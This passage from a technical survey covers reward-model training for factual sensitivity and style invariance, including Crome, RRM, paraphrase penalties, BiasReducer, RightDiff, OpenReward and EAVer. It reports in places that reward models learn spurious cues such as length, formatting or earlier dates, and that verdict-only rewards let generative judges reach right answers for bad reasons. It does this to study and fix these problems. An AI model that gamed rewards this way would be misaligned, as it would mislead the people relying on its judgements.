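Narrow edits, such as changing only the dates, can be worse than no edits if the edited facts carry too little of the useful signal. Let a be the dates' share of that signal, and suppose length is as informative in training as the two kinds of fact together. Under Joshi and He's assumptions, the squared error relative to an ideal model that ignores length is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with edits to dates alone. If dates carry a fifth of the signal, the error with edits is 0.33, twice as high as without them. If dates carry four fifths, it is 0.06, about a third as high. By this calculation, edits do harm when a is below one half. The paper puts the threshold higher, at about 0.77.

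In their experiments, models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that kind, compared with 74.9% for models trained on unedited data. On examples where the edit changed a negation, they scored 55.0%, while the models trained on unedited data scored 69.3%. Adding more kinds of edit while keeping the dataset the same size improved accuracy on a different dataset.

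The danger is milder for a reward model trained on pairs, because a pair that differs only in its dates leaves the weight on causes roughly unchanged. Edited pairs still do harm indirectly, because once the model has learned from them to score responses with wrong dates much lower, it learns little about causes from an ordinary pair in which the worse response gets both dates and causes wrong. A reward model trained to label single responses as correct or incorrect would face the full danger.

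### Choosing a mix

The evidence favours combining planted and natural errors. Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests starting with about equal numbers, and the planted errors should isolate individual facts. Most planted pairs should have one to three errors, because a reward model will have to detect differences that small. Some should have more, to give a stronger signal early in training. Responses that are wrong throughout are best left out. The errors should cover several kinds of fact and be spread across different responses, with extra weight on topics where the policy makes mistakes. Score gaps can help remove doubtful human labels, but they are a poor filter for planted errors that the builder has already checked.

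The case for variety is the strongest part of this advice because theory and experiments on several tasks support it. The proportions are much less certain, since none of these studies trained reward models on factual pairs with different numbers of errors and then tested them on natural mistakes. The best mix may also depend on the reward model's existing knowledge.

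## Training for sensitivity to facts and indifference to style

Minimal factual pairs leave a reward model's existing preferences about style unchanged, which limits how much they can help. Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 points for a list and 0.2 for getting the key fact right. Training on such pairs might raise the reward for the correct fact to 1.0. A correct paragraph would then beat a wrong list by 0.2 points instead of losing by 0.6. But a policy would still gain 0.8 points by adding a list, which is usually easier than getting a fact right.

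Developers normally train on ordinary preference pairs at the same time, and these keep raising the reward model's weight on lists. The simplest way to lower it is to train on tie pairs, each made up of two responses that differ in style but are labeled equally good.

### How Crome builds its pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that combines edited pairs with tie pairs. The method distinguishes attributes that causally determine a response's quality, such as accuracy and relevance, from spurious features, such as length. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the quality attributes. It also assumes that this dependence would stay the same if different people labelled the responses or different models wrote them, while the correlations between spurious features and labels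 might change. A developer therefore needs to list only the quality attributes, which are few, and not the spurious features.

Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the list. For each question, it names five attributes, gives them importance weights that add up to 1, and describes what would raise or lower each one. In the paper's example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and the attributes are accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). The paper also uses format and length as its standard examples of spurious features. Counting format as part of quality is reasonable here because the user asked for a table, but it means that Crome does not train a reward model to ignore format everywhere.

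Gemini then rewrites the responses one attribute at a time, improving the rejected response and degrading the chosen one. It is instructed to keep everything else the same, and each rewrite is paired with its original. These pairs can be far from minimal factual pairs, as the global warming example shows. The version with degraded accuracy claims that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter, that cleared land warms because it becomes smoother, and that global warming has one major cause. The rejected response had no obvious factual error to correct, so the accuracy upgrade added explanations of the greenhouse effect and of how land reflects sunlight. These made the response considerably longer, so training on the pair rewards completeness and length along with accuracy.

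Crome's quality check also favours large edits, because a language model is instructed to pass a degraded response only if the attribute is "noticeably weakened, not subtly reduced". A one-word error like the one in the Schrödinger's cat example might well fail, so the check could discard many of the pairs most useful for teaching factual sensitivity.

Crome makes most of its tie pairs by placing two responses to one question under an unrelated question. Two biographies of Marie Curie are equally useless as answers to "How do I fix a dripping tap?", even if one is longer or better formatted. Crome does this with edited pairs as well as original ones, which should help keep the reward model from relying on the editor's habits. If a reward model scores the "Krakow" version of the biography lower only because the edited sentence reads oddly, it will also score that version lower under the tap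 question, where the two are labeled as equal.

A reward model can satisfy these ties even if it ignores style only when a response is off topic. It could give all irrelevant responses the same low score and still prefer lists among relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues say the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which doesn't make it indifferent to bullet points.

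In the last step, Crome filters the new pairs with an ordinary reward model trained only on the original data. The model predicts the probability that one response in each pair is better, and Crome keeps the pair if this prediction is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 1 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. Crome therefore keeps an edited pair if the model gives the better response less than an 80% chance of being better, which corresponds to a score gap below 1.39. It keeps a tie pair if the model gives either response more than a 70% chance, which corresponds to a gap above 0.85. The cat pair, with its gap of 0.01, would pass easily. The filter also keeps many mislabelled pairs, because a good reward model's predictions are far from wrong labels too.

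Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They generated roughly ten times as many edited pairs and an equal number of tie pairs. After filtering, the whole training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

### The combined loss

Crome adds a term for ties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = Σ −log σ(r_better − r_worse) + λ Σ tie(d)

tie(d) = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

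The first sum covers the original and edited pairs, and the second covers the tie pairs. d is the difference between the scores of two tied responses, and λ, which sets the weight of the ties, was 1 in the experiments. The tie term is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.77 at d = 0.8 and 1.13 at d = 2. Its slope is σ(d) − ½, so training pulls the two scores together, more strongly when they are further apart.

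The equation printed in the 2025 paper has a minus sign in front of λ, in both the main text and the appendix. With that sign, training would push tied scores apart, and the loss could fall without limit. According to the accompanying text, the term should bring the scores together, and tie pairs improved the results, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint and not what the team ran. Implementing Crome as described requires a plus sign.

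The formula also shows how much tie pairs can reduce a bias. A tie pair has the same effect as a pair on which labellers split evenly. For example, the 65.5% preference for lists in the Skywork data corresponds to a weight of 0.64 points. Adding an equal number of tie pairs that differ in the same way lowers the effective rate to 57.8% and the weight to 0.31. With nine times as many tie pairs, the weight falls to 0.06. Adding more tie pairs shrinks the bias further but does not remove it while the biased pairs remain in the training set.

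### What Crome achieved

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched responses to the data. They trained two types of reward model. A pairwise model takes both responses as input and predicts which is better, while a scoring model scores each response separately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model and category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
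|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise: average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scoring: average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |

Crome had the highest average for all three base models and both types of reward model. But safety and reasoning account for over 90% of the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model's lead over RRM. Chat-Hard, where the responses in each conversation differ subtly, is probably the category closest to small factual changes in ordinary answers. Crome scored below RRM there in three of the six comparisons. PPO needs a scoring model, and the scoring model's lead over RRM was only 2.0 points, compared with 5.3 for the pairwise model.

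A second test was based on *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which changed RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or wrapping the text in quotation marks. Because the data had not been released, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it and reported on 23 of the changes. Crome's pairwise model did better than the others on 21 of them. Its average accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training. Its lead over RRM was 8 points, but it already led by 5.3 points on the unaltered inputs.

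In best-of-n selection, each reward model chose among responses from Gemma-2-9B to the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 judged the results.

| n | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome is clearly better in this test, but its advantage does not grow as n increases. It won about two thirds of the decided comparisons at every n (last column), and its lead grew only because there were fewer ties. Two reward models will often pick the same response out of four, but less often out of thirty-two. Srivastava and colleagues take the growing lead as a sign that Crome resists rare spurious features, which turn up more often as n increases, but the drop in ties seems a simpler explanation.

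In a safety test, harmful answers became more common as n increased, but the rise was smaller with Crome than with an ordinary reward model. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% at n = 2 to 42.1% at n = 32 with the ordinary model, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

The best evidence for tie pairs comes from comparing Crome's variants. The variant trained on edited pairs without ties did worst on both RewardBench and the altered inputs. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On the altered inputs, the best ties were those in which Gemini rewrote the rejected response to match the chosen one's content but kept the rejected response's style. Both responses in these ties are relevant, so the reward model cannot satisfy the label by ignoring style only in off-topic answers. However, if the rewrite gets a fact wrong, the label trains the reward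 model to ignore the error.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of factual edits. Accuracy was typically one of five attributes, and no variant was trained on accuracy edits alone. RewardBench has no category for facts, and GPT-4 judged relevance and comprehensiveness as well as accuracy. Crome is therefore good evidence that edits and ties work well together, but only indirect evidence that they make a reward model sensitive to small factual errors, such as a wrong date.

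### What the theorem assumes

Srivastava and colleagues also prove a theorem about learning from edited pairs. Every attribute is either present or absent. The true reward is a sum of weights on k quality attributes and on combinations of two of them. The learned reward can also use ℓ spurious features. Each edit flips one quality attribute and leaves the other quality attributes and every spurious feature unchanged. If a regression that favours small weights is fitted to m edited pairs, then with high probability

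error ≤ 4√2 × S × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m))

where S is the total size of the true weights, leaving out the largest few (fewer than k/80 of them). The attraction of this result is that ℓ appears only inside a logarithm. With five quality attributes, raising the number of spurious features from 100 to 10,000 increases the square-root term by only 41%. This fits the idea that a developer need not know what the spurious features are.

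But the bound is too loose to be useful for Crome's five attributes. With k = 5, k/80 is less than one, so S includes every weight and the bound is more than 4.5 times their total size, which is larger than the error from guessing zero for every weight.

Real text also violates the assumptions, because accuracy comes in degrees and editing one attribute often changes others, as in the longer global warming answer. The Crome paper acknowledges this and uses ties partly to compensate for it.

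The theorem also avoids the main problem with minimal factual pairs. Spurious features never change within its edited pairs, and a regression that favours small weights gives zero weight to any feature that never changes. This guarantee no longer holds when a reward model also trains on ordinary pairs, as Crome's does. The theorem helps explain how edits can isolate quality attributes, but it does not cover the tie pairs that improved Crome.

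### Mismatched responses and paraphrases

RRM reduces the reliance on style without editing responses. It pairs a response to a question with a response to some other question and labels the relevant one as better. The irrelevant response may be long or short, plain or formatted, so style does not predict the label. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, RRM raised Chat-Hard accuracy by 7 to 13 points over ordinary training for every model. But a biography with a wrong birthplace is just as relevant as a correct one, so RRM's pairs do not directly train factual sensitivity. They would complement minimal factual pairs well.

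Wu and colleagues instead penalise a reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Their training data, HelpSteer2, has human ratings of single responses, so the loss is a squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here, s is the human rating of response y, y′ is a paraphrase written by Llama 3 70B, and α was 10. The table gives accuracy on the original inputs, then on the altered ones.

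| Category | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalised model's accuracy fell less than the ordinary model's when the inputs changed, even for changes unlike paraphrasing. Responses obtained using the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using the ordinary one, in tests of best-of-64 selection and of fine-tuning on the selected responses. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings helped less than the penalty did.

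But accuracy on the original inputs fell in every category, by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues suspect that original RewardBench scores partly reflect overfitting, in which case some loss of accuracy matters little. The penalty may also have made the model less sensitive to real differences in quality. On safety, accuracy fell on the altered inputs as well, perhaps because the training data had no safety examples. On Chat-Hard, paraphrasing lowered accuracy almost as much with the penalty (6.4 points) as without it (6.6), although the penalty targeted paraphrases, possibly because a paraphrase can change the detail that made one response better when the two differ only subtly.

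### Training on the reward model's own failures

In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for responses that a particular reward model scores wrongly, without choosing in advance which features to vary. They start with a policy trained to give good responses. At each step, they choose, from its most likely next words, one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. They also train a second policy on reversed preferences and use it to produce bad responses with high scores, this time choosing words that raise the score.

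They do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, because earlier work found that these pairs have the most influence. They keep the new responses that reverse the ranking, label them correctly and retrain the model. On two datasets about harmlessness, the retrained model was more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With only 512 test pairs per dataset, neither fall is clearly different from zero.

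The method would be harder to use for facts. A policy trained to be harmless will usually stay harmless when it has to choose its second or third most likely word. But if the next word is the city where Marie Curie was born, the second most likely word may well be the wrong city. The supposedly good response would then contain an error, and its low score would be correct. The search would still be useful for finding candidates, but each response would need a fact-check before going into the training set.

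### Separating style inside the model

Another approach, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only the first. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. A separate predictor is trained to identify the preferred response from the second part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. A decoder must also reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so neither part can be empty.

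Yang and colleagues ran one of the few tests that bear directly on facts. On pairs from TruthfulQA, their reward model's accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 58.5% for one trained the ordinary way. They also tested sensitivity to a spurious feature by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When the phrase appeared at random in test pairs, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the planted feature, and theirs was 1.7 points lower. In mathematics, PPO with their reward model reached an average final-answer accuracy of 74.0% on the main test sets, compared with 67.8% with the ordinary one.

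It is less clear why the method works. Yang and colleagues call the first part causal, but the only supervision comes from preference labels. If length helps predict those labels, training will tend to keep it in the first part, and the separate predictor will help remove it from the second. The limit on information can remove length from the first part, because it makes the model drop features that improve prediction too little for the information they use. A one-word factual difference that rarely decides a label might be dropped for the same reason. The TruthfulQA result suggests that this did not happen with common misconceptions, but those pairs are not matched in style, so they do not test it directly.

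### Reweighting the data and editing the final layer

Two methods from 2026 reduce style bias without new preference pairs or paraphrases. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted the existing training pairs. The researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and measured each copy's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If the copies that did worse on a pair also did worse on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The researchers solved for weights that would raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy, then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs.

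The strongest version raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points but lowered easy accuracy by 14.0 points and normal accuracy, where the styles match, by 1.5. The results for chat, the part of RM-Bench that tests facts about the world, are more informative.

| Chat comparisons | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
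| Reweighted data | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 | 0.65 | −0.01 |

The last two columns use the same bell-curve estimate as before. The preference for longer, more formatted answers disappeared, while sensitivity to content stayed about the same. This shows that making a reward model indifferent to style need not make it less sensitive to facts. The training target and the test both came from RM-Bench, so the result may be less clear-cut on other data. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell by 1.4 points.

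The one serious side effect was a drop in normal accuracy, from 92.2% to 75.4%, on harmless prompts that a model should answer but might refuse. The researchers traced much of this drop to training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The new weights tended to count against longer responses, but in these pairs the longer response was better because it answered the question. Reducing reliance on length can therefore also make a reward model miss real differences in quality that correlate with length.

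BiasReducer, the method from Liu and colleagues that edits only the final layer, starts with an encoder. The encoder learns which patterns in the model's representation correspond to features such as length, confidence and flattery, partly from pairs of controlled rewrites. One part of its training picks up changes that all the rewrites share, so that the encoder does not mistake the editor's habits for one of these features. If w is the list of weights in the final layer and C is the direction associated with a feature, the edit is

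w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, the score no longer depends on anything along C. For each feature, BiasReducer sets λ so that accuracy on a validation set falls by no more than a fixed amount. On a new dataset, it finds the features that affect the scores most and applies the corresponding edits, without labels.

Besides the 8.3-point gain on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the edits raised accuracy by an average of 18.0 points on human preferences that conflict with style, and 6.9 points on a benchmark of judging biases. Extra training with a version of RRM raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same three tests. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy with the edited reward, its responses averaged 285 words, compared with 331 with the original reward, and a language model judge rated them slightly higher. These benchmarks measure resistance to bias, so the gains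 do not show whether the edited models became more or less sensitive to facts.

### How invariance can erase a small factual difference

The formula for BiasReducer's edit shows one way a reward model can lose factual sensitivity. Suppose the model has only two internal features, with weights of 2 and 1, and C points along the first, which mostly represents confidence. Correcting a factual error raises the first feature by 0.3, because the network represents the correct claim as slightly more confident, and the second by 0.4. The correction is worth 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0 points before the edit but only 0.4 after it, because the edit removes the first feature's contribution. The edit preserves the full factual gap only if the change in the representation has no component along C. Limiting the loss of overall accuracy gives some protection, but a validation set with few small factual errors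 would barely reveal the lost sensitivity to them.

Imperfect paraphrases are a more direct danger. Imagine that each response has one key fact, that half the responses get it right, and that a correct fact is worth one point in the human ratings. If a paraphrase changes whether the fact is right with probability q, minimising Wu and colleagues' loss gives a weight on the fact of

1 / (1 + 4αq)

With α = 10 and perfect paraphrases, the weight is 1. The weight falls to 0.56 if one paraphrase in fifty changes the fact, and to 0.33 if one in twenty does. A strong penalty therefore requires very accurate paraphrases. This toy model exaggerates the problem if the reward model can detect which paraphrases changed the fact, but the same risk applies to any tie pair made by rewriting. Ties under unrelated questions avoid this risk because they don't depend on a rewrite preserving the facts.

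Training on even perfect paraphrases might make a reward model somewhat less sensitive to factual errors. A one-word error and a harmless one-word substitution both change the model's representation only slightly. If the model does not separate them well, training it to ignore the substitution may also make it ignore the error. None of the studies above tested this on minimal factual pairs.

To test whether invariance training has made a reward model less sensitive to facts, a tester needs to vary the facts and the style separately. For each prompt, the tester can prepare a correct and a wrong response, each as plain prose and as a list, and score all four before and after the training. The numbers below are invented.

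| Response | Before training | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Correct, list | 2.80 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| Wrong, plain | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.95 |
| Wrong, list | 2.40 | 1.70 | 1.99 |
| Value of the correct fact | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Value of the list | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Before training, the reward model scores the wrong list above the correct paragraph. After training with either method, it scores the correct paragraph higher, so both methods score perfectly on the hard comparison. Method B also looks slightly better on a test of style invariance. Only the size of the factual gap shows that method B has removed most of the model's sensitivity to the fact, leaving PPO with almost nothing to learn from. With real reward models, the tester should compare standardised gaps.

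A stricter test compares one-word errors with one-word placebo edits, such as replacing "shows" with "illustrates" in the answer about Schrödinger's cat. The tester makes both kinds of edit to thousands of responses, including ones about obscure facts, and measures how much each kind lowers the score on average, before and after training. If both drops shrink by the same proportion relative to the spread of ordinary scores, the reward model has become less sensitive to small edits in general. The developer should then check the tie pairs for changed facts, reduce λ or α, or add more minimal factual pairs.

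## Reward models that reason, search or score each claim

Training on minimal factual pairs adds little to a reward model's knowledge, but it can connect existing knowledge to the score. For example, the model can learn to give a higher score to a response that names Paris, rather than Lyon, as the capital of France. If a pair differs in whether a village footbridge opened in 1883 or 1886, the model has no such knowledge to use, and the best it can do with similar dates is give both versions the same score.

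Worse, training may teach the reward model to prefer earlier dates whatever the truth. If the editor made 60% of the wrong dates by moving the year forward, always preferring the earlier date will be right 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when earlier dates score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. With τ = 0.1, that gap would make a trained policy's odds of stating the earlier date about 57 times higher. Balancing the edits between earlier and later years would remove this cue, but it wouldn't give the reward model the bridge's opening date.

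Researchers have tried having the reward model write an analysis before judging, search for evidence, or score parts of a response separately. Of these, only searching can supply facts that the model lacks.

### Writing an analysis before the verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes an analysis, and names the better response. Writing the analysis lets it recall facts and compare claims one at a time, whereas an ordinary reward model has to do all of this in a single pass. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Because this reward depends only on the verdict, the model can be rewarded for a correct verdict based on bad reasons.

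In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. They then asked 19 language models for a verdict and five reasons, and computed the share of the human reasons each model matched. Each model reason could match only one human reason, so a vague one couldn't count for several. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

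In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred response B because response A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, although B failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. o3 found three of these four points, while o3-mini found none and instead praised B's emoji and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters. A reward model that judges facts the way o3-mini did would favour a response for claiming to be accurate.

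Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the share of human reasons that the model matched fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. They then multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons, with more credit for matches near the top of the list. This raised the share matched to 37.2% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. The chat part of RM-Bench is small, but both models they tested were more accurate on it with the combined reward than with the verdict reward alone. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.9% compared with 68.7%, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% compared with 72.3%.

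Annotators' reasons are an imperfect training target for factual accuracy, because the model earns no reward for finding an error they missed, such as a wrong date.

A model can also misjudge individual points in its analysis to fit its overall verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a reward model, STEP-GRM, that lists criteria, compares the responses on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. Rewarding only the verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. They therefore trained a second model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the overall verdict, and rewarded STEP-GRM for agreeing with it. Together with guidance from reference criteria, this raised accuracy to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on the verdict. The second model is needed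 only during training. It has no source to consult either, so it can check whether a judgement is independent of the verdict but not whether an obscure date is right.

### How RightDiff looks for the differences that matter

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a generative reward model to start from the differences between two responses. It works in four stages:

1. List up to six differences, quote both responses, and mark each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
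2. Turn the material differences into two to five rules that don't reveal which response is better.
3. Compare the responses on each rule.
4. Weigh the results and choose a response.

A larger model wrote the training demonstrations. When it wrote the rules, it saw the list of differences but not the responses, which made it harder to invent rules in support of a favourite. After learning from 50,000 demonstrations, RightDiff trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 more pairs with the reward

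reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match score / K)

K is the number of points in a reference list of evidence. Another language model scores each of RightDiff's points from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the reference points. At most the first K points count, so listing dozens of differences doesn't help. If K is 4 and the scores are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, a right verdict earns their average, 0.575, and a wrong one earns nothing.

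When the model was rewarded only for its verdict, 21.6% of its verdicts were right but lacked the reference evidence. With the full reward, this fell to 5.1%, and RM-Bench accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.1%. The paper calls the 8-billion-parameter model state of the art, but its comparison omits Wang and colleagues' model, which scored 87.1%, and the best Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which score above 90%.

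The first stage suits minimal factual pairs because it can reduce a response with twenty claims to the one that needs checking. But RightDiff can't check whether that claim is true. The instructions for the demonstrations forbid the model to supply facts that the responses don't contain. During reinforcement learning, the model that scores the evidence checks whether RightDiff describes the responses accurately, not whether the responses are true. An analysis could quote "1883" and "1886" correctly, call the difference material, and confidently declare 1883 right without evidence. If the guess matched the label, the analysis could earn the full reward, since finding the only difference in a minimal pair is easy.

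RightDiff and STEP-GRM select pairs for reinforcement learning in a way that could make such guessing more common. To focus on difficult comparisons, both keep a pair if the model judges it correctly in two to six of eight attempts. But a model that guesses at random falls in this range 93% of the time. If developers applied the same filter to minimal factual pairs, it would favour facts the model doesn't know. They could avoid this by first asking the model the underlying question, such as when the bridge opened, and dropping pairs about facts it can't recall.

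Written analyses also take more compute than scores. RightDiff can generate up to 2,048 tokens per judgement, while an ordinary reward model reads each response once and generates no text. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the developer runs each in both orders to cancel any bias toward the response shown first.

### Searching before judging

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that gathers evidence before it compares two long responses. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical papers on PubMed. At each step it either chooses a tool and writes a query, or stops and gives a verdict. Each search result is added to its input for the next step.

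To make each training pair, the researchers had a language model write a question about a document. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one, which gave them 27,000 pairs without human labelling. The two answers can differ in detail, coverage and style as well as accuracy, so these are not minimal factual pairs.

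OpenReward receives a reward for a correct verdict and, only if the verdict is correct, a smaller one for choosing the right search tool. When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the model searched less and guessed more. When they gave the tool reward whether or not the verdict was correct, the model searched far too much.

On new pairs made the same way, the 7-billion-parameter version of OpenReward was 91.3% accurate. A generative reward model of the same size, trained on the same pairs but unable to search, reached 68.0%, so searching probably made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63.2% even with search tools. OpenReward may therefore have learned to recognise answers written from a document, as well as to check facts. On two benchmarks built by other researchers, it averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for the best model without search. Those benchmarks mostly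 test general quality, so they provide little evidence of how well it checks facts.

Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to choose preference pairs for DPO. A 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 39.0% to 43.3% on TruthfulQA but stayed at about 50% on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

The evidence can also be wrong or out of date. OpenReward's copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, so a correct response that names Charles III as the British monarch would contradict it. Using such a model as a reward would train the policy to agree with the reward model's sources, even where they are wrong.

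### What it costs to check every claim

OpenReward gives one verdict for two whole responses and may never search for the claim that is wrong. A verifier checks a single response claim by claim. VeriScore extracts claims, searches for evidence and judges each claim in separate steps. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train one model to do all three.

EAVer lists the claims in a response, groups those about the same subject, and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short note on the evidence, and judges each claim. It learned this from 1,447 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the correct labels but had to reach them by actually investigating. An optional second training stage uses pairs of demonstrations that are identical except for the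 verdicts. About half of the pairs fix a wrongly accepted claim and the rest fix a wrongly rejected one, so the model can't succeed just by rejecting more claims.

Models do badly when they judge claims from memory. Without search, Qwen3-8B accepted about 89% of unsupported claims on both test sets, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% on one and 42% on the other. Some of these claims may be true but hard to confirm, so the figures overstate how many falsehoods the models accepted. After EAVer training and with search, Qwen3-8B accepted 42% and 36% on the two sets.

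EAVer averaged 3.1 searches per response, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore, and 106.9 for the older SAFE. For a PPO batch of 1,024 responses, that comes to roughly 3,200, 16,000 and 109,000 searches. EAVer needs fewer searches because it shares evidence between related claims and skips searches when confidence is high, so it may never check a confident mistake.

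EAVer was least accurate on claims it rated as medium confidence, at 67.3%, compared with 85.1% for high confidence and 80.4% for low. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search finds pages with both years and the model can easily pick the wrong one. Claims with unusual names or technical terms lead to narrower searches and clearer evidence.

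A verifier can also miss a claim altogether. EAVer's claim lists matched the reference lists with an F1 of 0.81 on one test set and 0.74 on the other. The researchers scored its verdicts only on the claims that matched, so the acceptance rates above leave out any wrong claim that EAVer failed to extract.

### Scoring parts of a response

When a response gets only one score, a policy needs many examples to learn which part lowered it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had people mark the irrelevant or incorrect passages in responses, so that the reward could be lowered for those passages specifically. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), this made reinforcement learning significantly more effective, but human marking takes too much work for the amounts of data developers now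 use.

Nikulkov's alternative, temporally coherent reward modelling, needs only ordinary preference labels. A standard reward model computes an output after every token, but training uses only the last one and the rest are mostly noise. Halfway through two responses, the outputs of a standard model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 51.1% of the time. The new method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

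loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + 0.01 × Σ (r_k − r_final)² + 0.1 × Σ (r_k − r_{k+1})²

Here r_k is the running score after token k, and the sums cover both responses. The first penalty pulls each running score towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the next running score. Training treats the later score as fixed, so only the earlier one moves. A squared penalty is smallest at the average, so the running score becomes a forecast of the final score. If responses with the same opening end with scores of 1 and 3 equally often, the best running score for that opening is 2. The forecast should drop when a wrong statement appears.

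Nikulkov tested this with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" got the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the opening words and jumped at "Rome". Adding "also known as The City of Love", a nickname usually given to Paris, lowered the score, as did adding "GA", which changed the answer to a town in the US state of Georgia. But the score also fell when the answer continued with the correct nickname, "also known as The Eternal City", and it recovered only partly. Unnecessary words can therefore cause a drop even when the answer contains no error.

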